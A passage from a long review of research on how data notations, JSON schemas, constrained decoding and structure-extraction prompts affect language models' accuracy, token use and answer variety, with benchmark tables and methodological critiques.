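| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 86% | 88% | 90% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 84% | 88% | 83% | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 83% | 85% | 83% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 78% | 78% | 76% | 76% | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 79% | 75% | 74% | 5.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 72% | 73% | 75% | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 80% | 79% | 70% | 10.2 |
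| Kimi K2 | 82% | 71% | 77% | 71% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 60% | 72% | 59% | 61% | 13.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% | 71% | 51% | 63% | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 49% | 45% | 48% | 9.8 |

McMillan concludes that open models are more sensitive to notation, with gaps of 9.8 to 20.1 points, compared with 1.6 to 5.4 for the leading companies' models. But the second range excludes Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a gap of 12.2 points, so weaker models may be more sensitive whether or not they are open.

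Chance probably accounts for a good part of the gaps. With about 100 questions per notation and an accuracy of 75%, the best and worst of four independent sets of answers would differ by almost nine points on average, even if the notation made no difference. The noise here should be lower because the questions were the same for every notation. Still, a gap of about ten points is weak evidence that a model does better with one notation than another, while Llama 4 Maverick's 20-point gap is stronger evidence.

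Across the two studies, Haiku did best with YAML on database queries but worst with plain key-value lines in the Book of Veyra, although the two notations look much alike. The tasks and lengths were very different, so these results need not conflict. But even for a single model, a good result with one notation may not carry over to another task.

McMillan also found that notation can affect how a model interprets an ambiguous request. A question about a "customer's state" could mean the state in the customer's home address or the one recorded for the transaction. With Markdown, 72% of the models chose one of these readings, but with YAML only 33% chose the same one. Claude Opus 4.5 handled such cases correctly in every notation. So for weaker models, the choice of notation may unintentionally affect which meaning the model chooses. McMillan advises spending effort on resolving the ambiguity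 in the description rather than on choosing a notation.

In one small medical study, giving models a checklist improved their accuracy far more than changing the checklist's notation did. *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (2025) describes a test in which ten models judged whether ten systematic reviews (structured summaries of earlier studies) met the requirements of *PRISMA*, a checklist of what such reviews should report. Without the checklist in the prompt, average accuracy was 45.2%. With it, accuracy was between 78.7% and 79.7%, whether the checklist was in Markdown, JSON, XML (a notation that labels each item with tags) or plain text.

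### The cost in tokens

If accuracy is about equal, the notation that uses fewer tokens is the natural choice, since developers pay by the token and a prompt has limited room. Repeated field names account for much of the cost. JSON and YAML include every field name in every record, as Nandakishore (2026) points out in *JTON*, while a table with one row per record needs each name only once.

This explains why two of the studies disagree about tables. Oh and colleagues found that tables used the fewest tokens in most cases, but in the Book of Veyra they used 37% more than plain lines. Eliav gives each entry its own table, which repeats all the attribute names and adds borders, so the tables add tokens without saving any.

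TOON, short for Token-Oriented Object Notation, applies the same idea as a table with less punctuation:

```
staff[2]{name,manager,office}:
  Ben,Ana,12
  Carl,Dina,12
```

However, a smaller file doesn't guarantee that a task will use fewer tokens. McMillan's TOON files were about 25% smaller than the YAML ones, yet the models used 38% more tokens with them on average (17,625 against 12,729). The models searched the files with grep, a command that prints every line matching a pattern, instead of reading them whole. TOON packs more onto each line, so each match returned more text. The models also had trouble finding search patterns that worked, and some tried patterns from SQL, JSON and YAML first. In the worst case, Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 16 searches with TOON for a question that took 3 with YAML.

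Claude Opus 4.5 rarely had to retry, and DeepSeek-V3.2 used 10% fewer tokens with TOON than with YAML. The prompt included no advice on searching TOON files, and such advice might have prevented many of the failed attempts. McMillan's files also used keywords such as TABLE and COL instead of the standard layout above, so the result may not apply to ordinary TOON.

Markdown took the most tokens in this test, 60% more than YAML, because searches returned rows full of table borders. The extra tokens disappeared when the whole description was in the prompt, so the model had nothing to search. YAML took the fewest, although Nandakishore reports that it takes 20% to 80% more tokens than JSON. The two figures measure different things, since McMillan counted all the tokens a model used on a task, including its searches. The layout of the JSON probably matters too, because line breaks and indentation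 add tokens that a program doesn't need.

Kutschka and Geiger (2026), in *Notation Matters*, tested TOON in its standard form. They gave models tool descriptions and tool results in TOON, while the models still wrote their tool calls in JSON. They ran four open models, one of them both with and without reasoning, on four benchmarks. TOON used 2% to 18% fewer tokens than JSON on average, and accuracy fell by up to 9 points. TRON, which defines a shared record layout once and then lists only the values, used up to 27% fewer tokens. Qwen3-32B without reasoning had the largest token reduction with TRON and also the largest drop in accuracy, 14 points.

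The averages hide large differences between tasks. On one part of a function-calling benchmark, Mistral Small 24B's accuracy fell from 89% with JSON to 53% with TOON. On another benchmark, TOON improved the model's accuracy by 13 points and used 29% fewer tokens. Kutschka and Geiger suspect that the fall reflects how little TOON the model saw in training, but this wouldn't explain the improvement. TRON can also use more tokens than JSON, by up to 21% on tasks with only a few tools, because its opening definitions took more tokens than they saved.

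### Nested records

Tables and compact lists work best when every record has the same fields. Nested data doesn't fit easily into rows and seems harder for models to read.

*StrucText-Eval* (Gu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 29 tasks in eight notations, including JSON, YAML, XML and Markdown. Most of the data is meaningless strings, so a model can't answer from general knowledge. In one task, the model has to find the most deeply nested objects inside a JSON object. The harder set of 2,088 questions has up to three levels of nesting, with up to three branches at each level.

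All the models did worse with more levels and branches. On the harder set, GPT-4o scored 51.1%, Llama 3.1 70B 45.8% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 11.2%. Three of the researchers each answered 500 questions in about 17 hours and averaged 92.6%. They had an advantage because their team had written the question templates.

The scores don't isolate the effect of nesting, because deeper records were also much longer. Questions with one level and one branch averaged 573 characters of data, and those with three levels and three branches averaged 102,531. Some answers probably failed because of their form, since the scoring gave no credit to an answer whose text was less than 75% similar to the expected one. Three worked examples in the prompt raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 11.2% to 53.0% and GPT-4o's from 51.1% to 69.5%. The shortest available examples made almost no difference to either model, so it evidently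 mattered that the examples were realistically difficult.

The abstract's comparison, a fall from 74.9% on the standard set to 45.8% on the harder one, is misleading because the scores come from different models and prompts. Llama 3.1 405B got the first score with a prompt that told it to plan its solution, and Llama 3.1 70B got the second with a basic prompt. The results also don't show which notation is easiest for models to read. Llama 3.1 70B scored 93.8% on JSON and 70.9% on LaTeX, a notation for typesetting documents, but on different tasks.

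These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. A more recent test suggests that reasoning models could still have trouble with nesting. *Structure-BiEval* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 0.94 for recovering information in simple tasks but 0.31 in nested ones.

One way to avoid nesting is to split a record into a flat list of facts, as triples do. A test of whether this helps would have to present the same facts in nested and flat form at about the same length, and neither of these benchmarks did that.

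## JSON schemas that describe the answer

A structured input can describe the answer a model should write as well as the facts it should use. Developers usually do this with a JSON schema. Here is one for the question about who trained the manager of the person who shares Carl's office:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "reasoning": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "Each step from Carl to the answer"
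    },
    "answer": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "One person's name"
    }
  },
  "required": ["reasoning", "answer"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

A validator uses this schema to check finished JSON. The schema also works as instructions for a language model to explain the steps, then give one name, both as text, and add nothing else. The field names have a further effect because the model has to write them. Once it has written "reasoning", that word is part of the text from which it predicts the next word. The model never writes the descriptions, so they act only as instructions.

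The schema contains no facts about Ana or Carl, so it can't help a model work out who "she" is. It can only change how the model gets to its answer.

### Three ways to enforce a schema

The simplest way to get an answer that fits a schema is to put the schema in the prompt and ask the model to follow it. The model may still leave out a bracket or add a sentence before the JSON, and either error can break a program that expects only valid JSON.

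Some providers also offer a JSON mode, which makes valid JSON more likely but doesn't ensure that it has the right fields. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes a stricter method called constrained decoding. Software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what can come next. Before the model generates each token, the software sets the probability of every token the grammar doesn't allow to zero. For example, if the schema requires a number called "value", an opening curly bracket is valid at the start but not after `{"val`.

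In OpenAI's own tests, a version of GPT-4o trained on schemas matched them 93% of the time, and constrained decoding raised this to 100%. Constrained decoding enforces only the form of the answer, so the model can still put the wrong name in the answer field. A response that reaches its length limit can also stop halfway through an object.

Blocking tokens can also distort the answer. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, point out that the software checks each token only against the rules, not against the answer the model was likely to write. Suppose a schema allows only "Dina" or "Eve", and a model would write "Dina" with 40% probability, "Eve" with 5% and "Either Dina or Eve" with 55%. If "Eve" and "Either" both begin with the token "E", that token has a probability of 60%, and the software allows it because it could begin "Eve". Only "ve" is valid after that,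 so the model answers "Eve" 60% of the time, although "Dina" was originally eight times as likely as "Eve".

### Reasoning before or after the answer

With the schema above, a correct response might be:

```
{"reasoning": "Ben shares Carl's office. Ana manages Ben. Dina trained Ana.",
 "answer": "Dina"}
```

With the fields the other way round, it would be:

```
{"answer": "Dina",
 "reasoning": "Ben shares Carl's office. Ana manages Ben. Dina trained Ana."}
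```

A model writes from left to right and can't revise what it has written. In the first response, "Dina trained Ana" is already written when the model reaches the answer, so it only has to copy a name. In the second, it has to work through all three steps internally before writing any of them. If it writes "Eve", later reasoning can't change that answer, and the model may well invent a step to fit it. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that prompts that required the conclusion first undid the benefit of a reasoning method that otherwise worked.

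Conventional software treats a JSON object the same whether the reason or the answer comes first, because JSON objects have no order. But the order can affect a language model's answer, and this has spoiled experiments. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested models on joining the last letters of several words. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 56.7% in plain text but only 1.8% in JSON mode, where all its responses put the answer before the reason.

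Castillo (2024), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, found a similar fault in Google's software for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The software sorted fields alphabetically, so "answer" came before "reasoning" regardless of their order in the schema. Renaming "answer" to "solution" put the reasoning first and removed the drop in performance. On school mathematics problems, Castillo measured 93.0% accuracy with an enforced schema, compared with 47.8% for Tam and colleagues, though their prompts also differed.

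The order affects some models more than others. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) reports that LLaVA, a model that reads images as well as text, was much more sensitive to the order than another model. Asking for the reasoning first also made answers harder to extract, until further training made the models' formatting consistent.

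### "Let Me Speak Freely?" and its critics

Tam and colleagues were the first to argue systematically that format restrictions harm reasoning. They tested five models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks, with nine variations of each prompt. The table shows average scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on a task of choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases. For JSON, the prompt described the required fields, but no software enforced them.

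| Model | Mathematics, text | Mathematics, JSON | Diagnosis, text | Diagnosis, JSON |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.2% | 41.6% | 60.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.5% | 84.2% | 22.9% | 53.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 23.4% | 33.8% | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6% | 49.3% | 44.1% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7% | 48.9% | 12.0% | 23.4% |

JSON lowered three models' mathematics scores by more than 25 points, but it improved every model's diagnoses. In JSON mode, Gemini's diagnosis score rose further, to 84.9%. The researchers suggest that JSON mode helps with classification by narrowing the possible answers. Differences were smaller and less consistent on the other classification tasks, except for one on which Llama 3 8B lost 26 points.

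Tam and colleagues argue that unreadable output was not the main cause of the losses. This holds for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which produced almost no unreadable answers. But about 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON answers to the mathematics problems were unreadable, which could account for most of its steep drop in score. When the prompt asked for JSON without specifying any fields, Claude scored 87.0% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 74.7%, about the same as in plain text. JSON syntax alone therefore did little to lower these two models' scores.

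In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt argues that the prompts were to blame. Kurt works for .txt, which makes constrained-decoding tools, and so has an interest in the result, but the main complaint is easy to check. One JSON-mode prompt told Llama 3 8B to "use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. With a proper prompt and a worked example, Kurt found that the same model did slightly better with constrained decoding than without it on all three reasoning tasks (78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%). These gains are too small to show that constraints help. The four-point gain on the last-letter task, for example, amounts to six of 150 questions. But the results suggest that bad prompts caused much of Llama's original loss.

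Castillo's results are less favourable to constrained decoding. With the field order fixed, Gemini 1.5 Flash did about equally well in free text and in JSON requested only in the prompt. When the schema was enforced, its score still fell from 97.2% to 86.2% on a task that requires tracking objects as people swap them.

*Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used causal inference, statistical methods for separating causes from correlations, to test whether the format itself caused such differences. With GPT-4o, it found no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. In three of the other five, the exact instructions also mattered. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was less affected by the format than GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

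### The request and the enforcement

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Among the six open models (3 to 32 billion parameters), a format significantly lowered accuracy in 72 of 144 combinations of model, task, format and enforcement, and raised it in four.

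Asking for a format lowered these models' accuracy by 3.9 points on average. Constrained decoding raised the share of valid responses from 55.7% to 92.2% but lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points. So constrained decoding can distort answers, as in the "Dina" and "Eve" example, but most of the loss here came from asking for the format.

Three of the four commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, did no worse on average when the prompt only asked for a format. Grok and GPT-5.4 nano did better on the logic puzzles in every format. The researchers say this is because the template made the models work through the clues more carefully. Some of the open models' rare gains had a similar cause. When answering in free text, Olmo 3.1 32B sometimes guessed without reasoning, and a required reasoning field stopped this.

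Enforcement badly hurt GPT-5.4 nano in formats other than JSON. With enforced XML, its mathematics score fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training on structured output covered mainly JSON.

### "Capacity, Not Format"

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that how much a format hurts performance depends on how much work it adds and whether the model has spare capacity. The main test, MATH-Hard, consists of 100 of the hardest problems from a competition mathematics dataset. In one prompt, Fan asked only for step-by-step reasoning and an answer. In the JSON and XML prompts, Fan asked for a description of the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the answer. Fan also tested a prompt for the same analysis in unformatted prose,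 to separate the effect of JSON from that of longer instructions.

| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prose | JSON | XML |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not reported | 44.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% | 34.3% |

JSON and XML look very different but did similar damage, which suggests that the syntax is not the cause. Varying the complexity of the JSON schema gave stronger evidence:

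| Model | No schema | Answer only | Simple, with reasoning | Separate steps | Full schema |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

A simple schema with a reasoning field barely lowered these models' scores. Lee and colleagues used simple schemas, which also explains why they saw no loss in Haiku 4.5 while Fan saw a loss of 36 points. The opposite danger is a schema with no room for reasoning, as GPT-4o's score of 17.0% shows.

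Fan also tried other ways of getting structured output from GPT-4o mini. Accuracy was 60% in free text and 51% in the provider's JSON mode, a drop that could be chance (p = 0.12). It was 34% with the full schema in the prompt. The JSON-mode test didn't impose this schema, so the comparison is better evidence about the burden of the schema than about JSON mode. When Fan forced the model to answer through a function call, in which it fills in values for a program to use, accuracy fell to 10%. The model wrote only those values, with no reasoning before them.

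The idea that formatting competes with reasoning for limited capacity has weaker support. Most of Haiku's loss came from a length limit of 2,048 tokens, which cut off 49% of its JSON responses. With a limit of 8,192, it scored 84.0%, higher than its score for detailed prose at the original limit. Fan reports no failures in extracting answers, but the scoring used the last number in any response that couldn't be parsed, so even a solution that was cut off counted as having an answer. GPT-4o mini is better evidence for the idea, because none of its responses hit the limit and raising the limit barely helped.

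The result for Sonnet is also uncertain. It scored 93.0% with the full schema in the complexity test but 60% and 63% in later reruns, while its other scores stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to changes in the provider's service, but the claim that strong models can handle a heavy schema depends on this condition. Sonnet and Haiku were also about equally accurate without a schema, so accuracy alone doesn't show which model has spare capacity. Fan points instead to the length of their solutions. On problems both solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665.

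Claude Opus 4.7 is the strongest model in either study. On 133 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, it scored 96.2% in free text and 91.0% in JSON, a difference of seven problems (p = 0.09). On graduate-level science questions, it scored 4.0 points lower in JSON, which could also be due to chance. Turning on extended thinking, in which the model reasons before it starts its response, raised its AIME score in JSON to 94.7%. Any loss of accuracy from JSON seems to be small for a model this strong.

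### Reasoning first and converting afterwards

If the problem comes from reasoning and formatting at the same time, a model can reason in free text first and then convert its answer to the required format. Tam and colleagues tried this with two separate requests, and most models did as well as they did with free text alone. Llama 3 8B did slightly worse because it made mistakes in the conversion.

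Lee and colleagues found that using two requests instead of one significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Extended thinking improved accuracy in 43 comparisons but worsened it in 11, mostly on the logic puzzles. It also failed to restore the quality of the models' writing in LaTeX, while converting the answer afterwards partly restored it. But two requests take longer than one and use about twice as many tokens.

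Fan put both stages in a single response. On MATH-Hard, this raised Haiku's score from 54.3% to 82.0% and GPT-4o mini's from 37.4% to 56.7%, close to their scores without JSON. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) propose a version with constrained decoding. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, and the software then starts enforcing the schema.

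A reasoning field at the start of a simple schema gives a model much the same opportunity, which may be why such a schema lowered performance so little in Fan's tests.

### Field names and nested answers

*Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026) tested whether a field's name affects the answers of seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The schema had one field for reasoning and one for the answer. Le changed only the name of the reasoning field, from "steps" to "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps".

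In one condition, Le changed the field name in the schema that the software enforced but left the old name in the prompt, so the models had to write a name that the prompt didn't contain. GSM8K scores rose for five models and fell for two. Qwen2.5-7B went from 81.3% to 89.1%, but Llama 3.2 3B dropped from 60.5% to 48.5%. When Le changed the name in both places, as a developer normally would, six of the seven models improved, including Llama 3.2 3B, which reached 68.5%. On harder mathematics problems, most of the effects were too small to distinguish from chance.

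A developer would more naturally put such an instruction in the field's description. Le's closest test to this used the long name in the prompt but enforced the short one, which raised all seven GSM8K scores by 1 to 14 points. None of these experiments varied the descriptions alone.

Nesting creates a different problem, because a model can write the right value in the wrong place. *Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026) describes a task in which the prompt supplies every value and the rules for arranging them, yet models still put whole records in the wrong group or at the wrong level. Sorting the input records sharply reduced grouping errors, and having the model write each record's full path instead of nesting the records did the same for level errors. Together, the two changes made every answer correct in the main test. So a flat list can make an answer easier to write, though the paths also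 changed the answer's length and punctuation, and any of these differences could have reduced the errors.

An unfamiliar notation can also cause errors. *Are LLMs Ready for TOON?* (Masciari, Orlando and colleagues, 2026) found that models wrote shorter answers in TOON but made more structural mistakes than in JSON, XML or YAML. The gap was smaller for larger models.

### Less varied answers

The format can also affect which answer a model picks when many are equally good. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) gave 44 models 31 requests such as "Name a tree" and asked for the reply either as one word or in JSON. When the models were asked to pick a word, "serendipity" made up 41% of the plain answers and 64% of the JSON ones. The number of different words fell from 52 in the plain answers to 36 in JSON.

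Parikh measured, in bits, how surprising each answer was given the other models' answers. Each extra bit means an answer is half as likely. The average fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits with JSON, which makes a typical answer about 16% more likely. Individually, only six models changed significantly, all towards the common answers. The most popular answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories, so JSON mostly strengthened existing preferences. There were striking exceptions, such as Claude Fable 5, which never answered "cerulean" when asked for a colour in plain chat but always did in JSON.

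Asking for XML reduced the variety of answers nearly as much as asking for JSON, but YAML and CSV had no significant effect, and putting the answer in square brackets made answers slightly more varied. Parikh suspects that models learn to give less varied answers in JSON and XML mainly during training for tool use, where they mostly write those two formats. As in the accuracy tests, most of the effect came from requesting the format rather than enforcing it. Among the 36 models that supported enforcement, average variety fell from 1.79 bits to 1.56 when Parikh asked for JSON, and to 1.53 with an enforced schema.

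Models give less varied answers in JSON than in conversation. This makes no difference to a question with one right answer, such as who trained Ben's manager, but it matters when a developer collects suggestions or simulated survey responses.

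## Asking the model to extract the structure before it answers

A reasoning field lets a model work through a problem before it answers. The model can also use this space to write down the entities in a text and the links between them, then answer from both the text and this structure. The model extracts the structure itself for each new question. Other systems use a separate parser to add a graph of each sentence's meaning, or build one graph in advance for a whole collection of documents.

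The method adds no information, because everything in a correct structure comes from text already in the prompt. Any gain has to come from stating relations explicitly, from the notation, or just from writing something relevant before the answer.

### A right answer and a wrong one

Take the puzzle that begins "Ana told Dina that she would manage Ben" and asks who trained the manager of the person who shares Carl's office. Suppose that "she" is in fact Ana. A model might first write:

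```
Entities: Ana, Ben, Carl, Dina, Eve
Links:
Ana  -> manages            -> Ben
Ben  -> shares office with -> Carl
Dina -> trained            -> Ana
Eve  -> trained            -> Dina
```

It then goes from Carl to Ben, from Ben to Ana and from Ana to Dina, and answers "Dina", which is correct.

In another run, the model takes "she" to mean Dina, so its first link is "Dina -> manages -> Ben". It then goes from Carl to Ben to Dina to Eve, and answers "Eve". The answer is wrong even though every step after the extraction is sound.

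An extraction error is easier to notice when it leads the search to a dead end than when it completes a path with a wrong link. If the model reverses a link and writes "Ana -> trained -> Dina", nobody in the structure has trained Ana, so the search stops there and the model has a reason to go back to the text.

### Structure of Thought

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *T2S-Bench & Structure-of-Thought*, proposed a general prompt for this method. It asks the model to identify a text's key nodes and the links between them, and then to answer based on both the text and the structure. They tested it with three models on eight tasks, against direct answers and chain-of-thought. Their table of exact scores covers two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B. These are Qwen's scores:

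| Task | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | Structure of Thought | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-hop questions (2WikiMultihopQA) | 46.9 | 59.0 | 63.2 | 65.3 |
| Multi-hop questions (HotpotQA) | 60.0 | 62.6 | 65.8 | 68.2 |
| Questions about research papers (Qasper) | 43.5 | 41.9 | 48.0 | 51.2 |
| Questions about contracts (ContractNLI) | 55.8 | 52.1 | 58.4 | 60.3 |
| Questions about long passages (QuALITY) | 37.8 | 38.4 | 41.4 | 42.8 |
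| Summaries of government reports (GovReport) | 32.0 | 25.7 | 37.3 | 41.2 |
| Summaries of meetings (QMSum) | 23.9 | 19.7 | 27.9 | 30.9 |
| Summaries of TV episodes (SummScreen) | 17.3 | 15.8 | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Average | 39.7 | 39.4 | 45.4 | 48.1 |

The reported average gain of 5.7% is in percentage points; the relative improvement is nearly 15%. Wang and colleagues write that the prompt consistently improves performance by over 5%, but Qwen gained more than five points on only three of the eight tasks. 2WikiMultihopQA improved most, by 16.3 points, which is over a third of the total gain. Chain-of-thought alone achieved 12.1 of those points, so most of the improvement on that task came from having the model write something before it answered.

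Chain-of-thought has a poor average because it lowered all three summary scores. On the five question tasks, it raised Qwen's average by 2.0 points, while Structure of Thought raised it by 6.6. Structure of Thought's list of main points and their connections is close to an outline, so it may suit summarising better than step-by-step reasoning does. Wang and colleagues did not compare this list with an ordinary outline or a list of key sentences, so the results don't show that the connections themselves helped.

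Llama gained 4.9 points on average with Structure of Thought and lost 2.3 with chain-of-thought. The two models started with almost the same average, so comparing them can't show whether the benefit shrinks as models get stronger.

The last column shows Qwen after reinforcement learning on 1,200 questions about structures described in scientific papers. Its average was then 8.4 points above direct answering, slightly less than the 8.6% reported in the abstract. Llama gained about 8.7 points. Wang and colleagues report no comparison with a model trained on the same number of ordinary reading questions, so some of this gain may come from general practice at answering questions about a text.

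### How well models extract a structure

The training questions belong to T2S-Bench, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues built from diagrams in scientific papers. These diagrams are useful because each paper's authors have already worked out the structure, and the surrounding text describes it. GPT-5.2 searched for suitable papers, and other models checked that each diagram consisted of nodes and links and that the text covered it. This produced 1,521 pairs of text and diagram, of which human experts kept 672.

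OpenAI's o3 then wrote multiple-choice questions from 32 templates, for example about which component a failure would affect first. One question, about a text describing a memory system for language models, is which component carries information from "Archival Storage" to "Working Context". Finding the answer, the "Function Executor", requires joining two links. Two models and 15 experts checked the questions, leaving about 1,700, of which 500 form the test set.

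Given only the text and the question, 45 models averaged 52.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest (81.4%), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (76.8%). The prompt told the models to output only the final answer, so those without built-in reasoning could not write out any steps first. The average also includes MiniMax-M2 at 4.2%, a score so low that many of its responses probably failed because of their form. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 checked the questions, which may have favoured them, though GPT-5.2 came only sixth.

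A separate test on 87 texts measures extraction. Models received each text with a graph whose nodes had only numbers, and had to label each node. The score, "node accuracy", is the average similarity in meaning between these labels and the correct ones, and the leaderboard on the T2S-Bench project page calls it "node similarity". Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 58.1%, which is not the share of entities it found. A sensible label in different words can lower the score. Swapping two correct labels can also lower it, even though a model may be unable to tell two nodes apart if they have the same connections.

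To test how well models extract links, the test supplied the labelled nodes and asked for the links between them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an F1 score of 86.9%. F1 combines the share of the actual links that a model finds with the share of its proposed links that are correct. Scores fell sharply as graphs grew, and Llama 3.1 8B scored nearly zero on graphs with more than 14 nodes.

Structure of Thought is harder than either test because the model has to find the nodes and the links together. Extraction errors compound along a path, as reasoning errors do. If a model has an independent 85% chance of extracting each link correctly, it gets every link in a five-link path right only 44% of the time. The model can still check the text, so a faulty structure need not lead to a wrong answer.

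The method may not need an accurate structure. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 44.4% for links, even with the correct nodes supplied, yet Structure of Thought improved its average on the eight tasks by 4.9 points. The texts in those tasks may be easier to structure than scientific ones, or much of the benefit may come from going over the text before answering. Researchers could test this by replacing some of the model's links with wrong ones and measuring how much of the gain remains, but Wang and colleagues report no such test.

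### Correct graphs and wrong conclusions

*Structure Guided Prompt* (2024) describes an earlier version of the method, tested on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The model is told to produce a graph and given a plan that suits the type of question, such as tracing a path between two people. Scores rose steeply on questions about family relationships and on puzzles in which people repeatedly swap objects. On the puzzles, the relative improvement over GPT-4 with chain-of-thought reached 146%.

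The gain was smaller on HotpotQA, whose passages were so long that the models left out some triples. The method did not consistently help with logical inference. The graphs mixed facts with rules and did not clearly separate a rule's premise from its conclusion, which made it hard for the models to apply the rules in the right order.

Even a correct graph did not guarantee a correct answer. In one puzzle, three dancers swap partners several times. GPT-4 recorded every swap correctly and finished with "(Alice, is dancing with, Jamie)", then concluded that Alice was dancing with Lola. Such mistakes were common. *Structure Guided Prompt* suggests having another model check the conclusion against the graph.

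The published examples are also inconsistent about the direction of a relation. In one answer, "(Seth, daughter, Rosa)" means that Rosa is Seth's daughter, but in another, "(Ruth, child, Seth)" means that Ruth is Seth's child. The prompt sets no rule for this, and a model that reads its own triple backwards will mistake a parent for a child. In the answer about Ruth, GPT-4 then treated Ruth's daughter as Seth's child and so mistook a niece for a sister, although it isn't clear that the direction of the triples caused the error.

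### Rewriting a problem as code

A program names its variables and marks its conditions with "if", so code also makes relations explicit. Puerto, Tutek and colleagues (2024), in *Code Prompting Elicits Conditional Reasoning Abilities in Text+Code LLMs*, had models translate a question and a document into code, then read that code and answer in ordinary language. Nobody ran the code, which also contained the original sentences as comments, notes that a computer ignores but a language model reads.

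For the puzzle about Ana, a rule such as "If Ana manages Ben, she must approve his leave" would become:

```
# If Ana manages Ben, she must approve his leave.
if ana_manages_ben:
    ana_must_approve_bens_leave = True
```

The researchers tested GPT-3.5, Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral 7B on questions whose answers depend on conditions, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. The models scored higher with code than with plain text in 11 of 15 comparisons. The largest gain was on the hardest version of BoardgameQA, a set of puzzles with conflicting rules, where GPT-3.5's score rose from 27.8 to 50.3. On ShARC, a test of applying written rules, GPT-3.5's score fell from 63.0 to 55.0.

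Puerto and colleagues conclude that the code format is essential, but their follow-up tests suggest that it accounts for only part of the gain. On the development questions for the three versions of BoardgameQA, code raised GPT-3.5's scores by about 15 to 22 points. When the researchers translated the code back into plain English, with each condition clearly stated, GPT-3.5 lost only 1 to 5 of those points. Clear conditions therefore seem to have mattered more than code syntax on these puzzles. On ConditionalQA, however, which has longer and more natural documents, code raised the score by only about one point, and the English version scored nearly five points below the code.

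GPT-3.5 scored 7 to 10 points lower on BoardgameQA when the original text came with completely unrelated code than when it came with the proper translation. These scores still appear to be higher than the plain-text scores, which is hard to explain as better reasoning. With plain text, GPT-3.5 answered "not enough information" too often, and adding code of any kind may have made it more likely to give a definite answer. These comparisons are rough because the researchers ran each variation only once and some of the plain-text scores varied widely between runs.

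There is better evidence that code helped GPT-3.5 keep track of facts. The researchers interrupted its reasoning after each step and asked about the current state of every key fact. Among questions it eventually answered correctly, it got 39% to 71% of these checks wrong with text and 4% to 15% with code. However, the text checks asked whether a statement was true, while the code checks asked for the value of a variable, so the wording may explain some of the gap.

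Some of the translations contained errors. Puerto and colleagues read ten from each model for ConditionalQA and found that eight of GPT-3.5's were perfect, six of Mixtral's and four of Mistral's. Several of the faulty ones were missing an "if". In the example above, this would leave a line stating that Ana must approve Ben's leave, whoever his manager is. The comments still contained the full sentence, so a model could recover the condition. Removing the comments lowered GPT-3.5's scores by 5 to 17 points, which is a good reason to keep the original text in the prompt alongside any structure.

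### Restructuring documents and building tables

Suppose that twenty memos each mention one person's salary, and the question asks for the average. A graph would be of little use here, but a table would put all the figures in one column. *StructRAG* (2024) describes a system that chooses a form to suit the task:

- a Markdown table for statistics
- a list of triples for long chains of facts
- an outline with numbered sections for summaries
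- pseudo-code, a loose form of program, for planning
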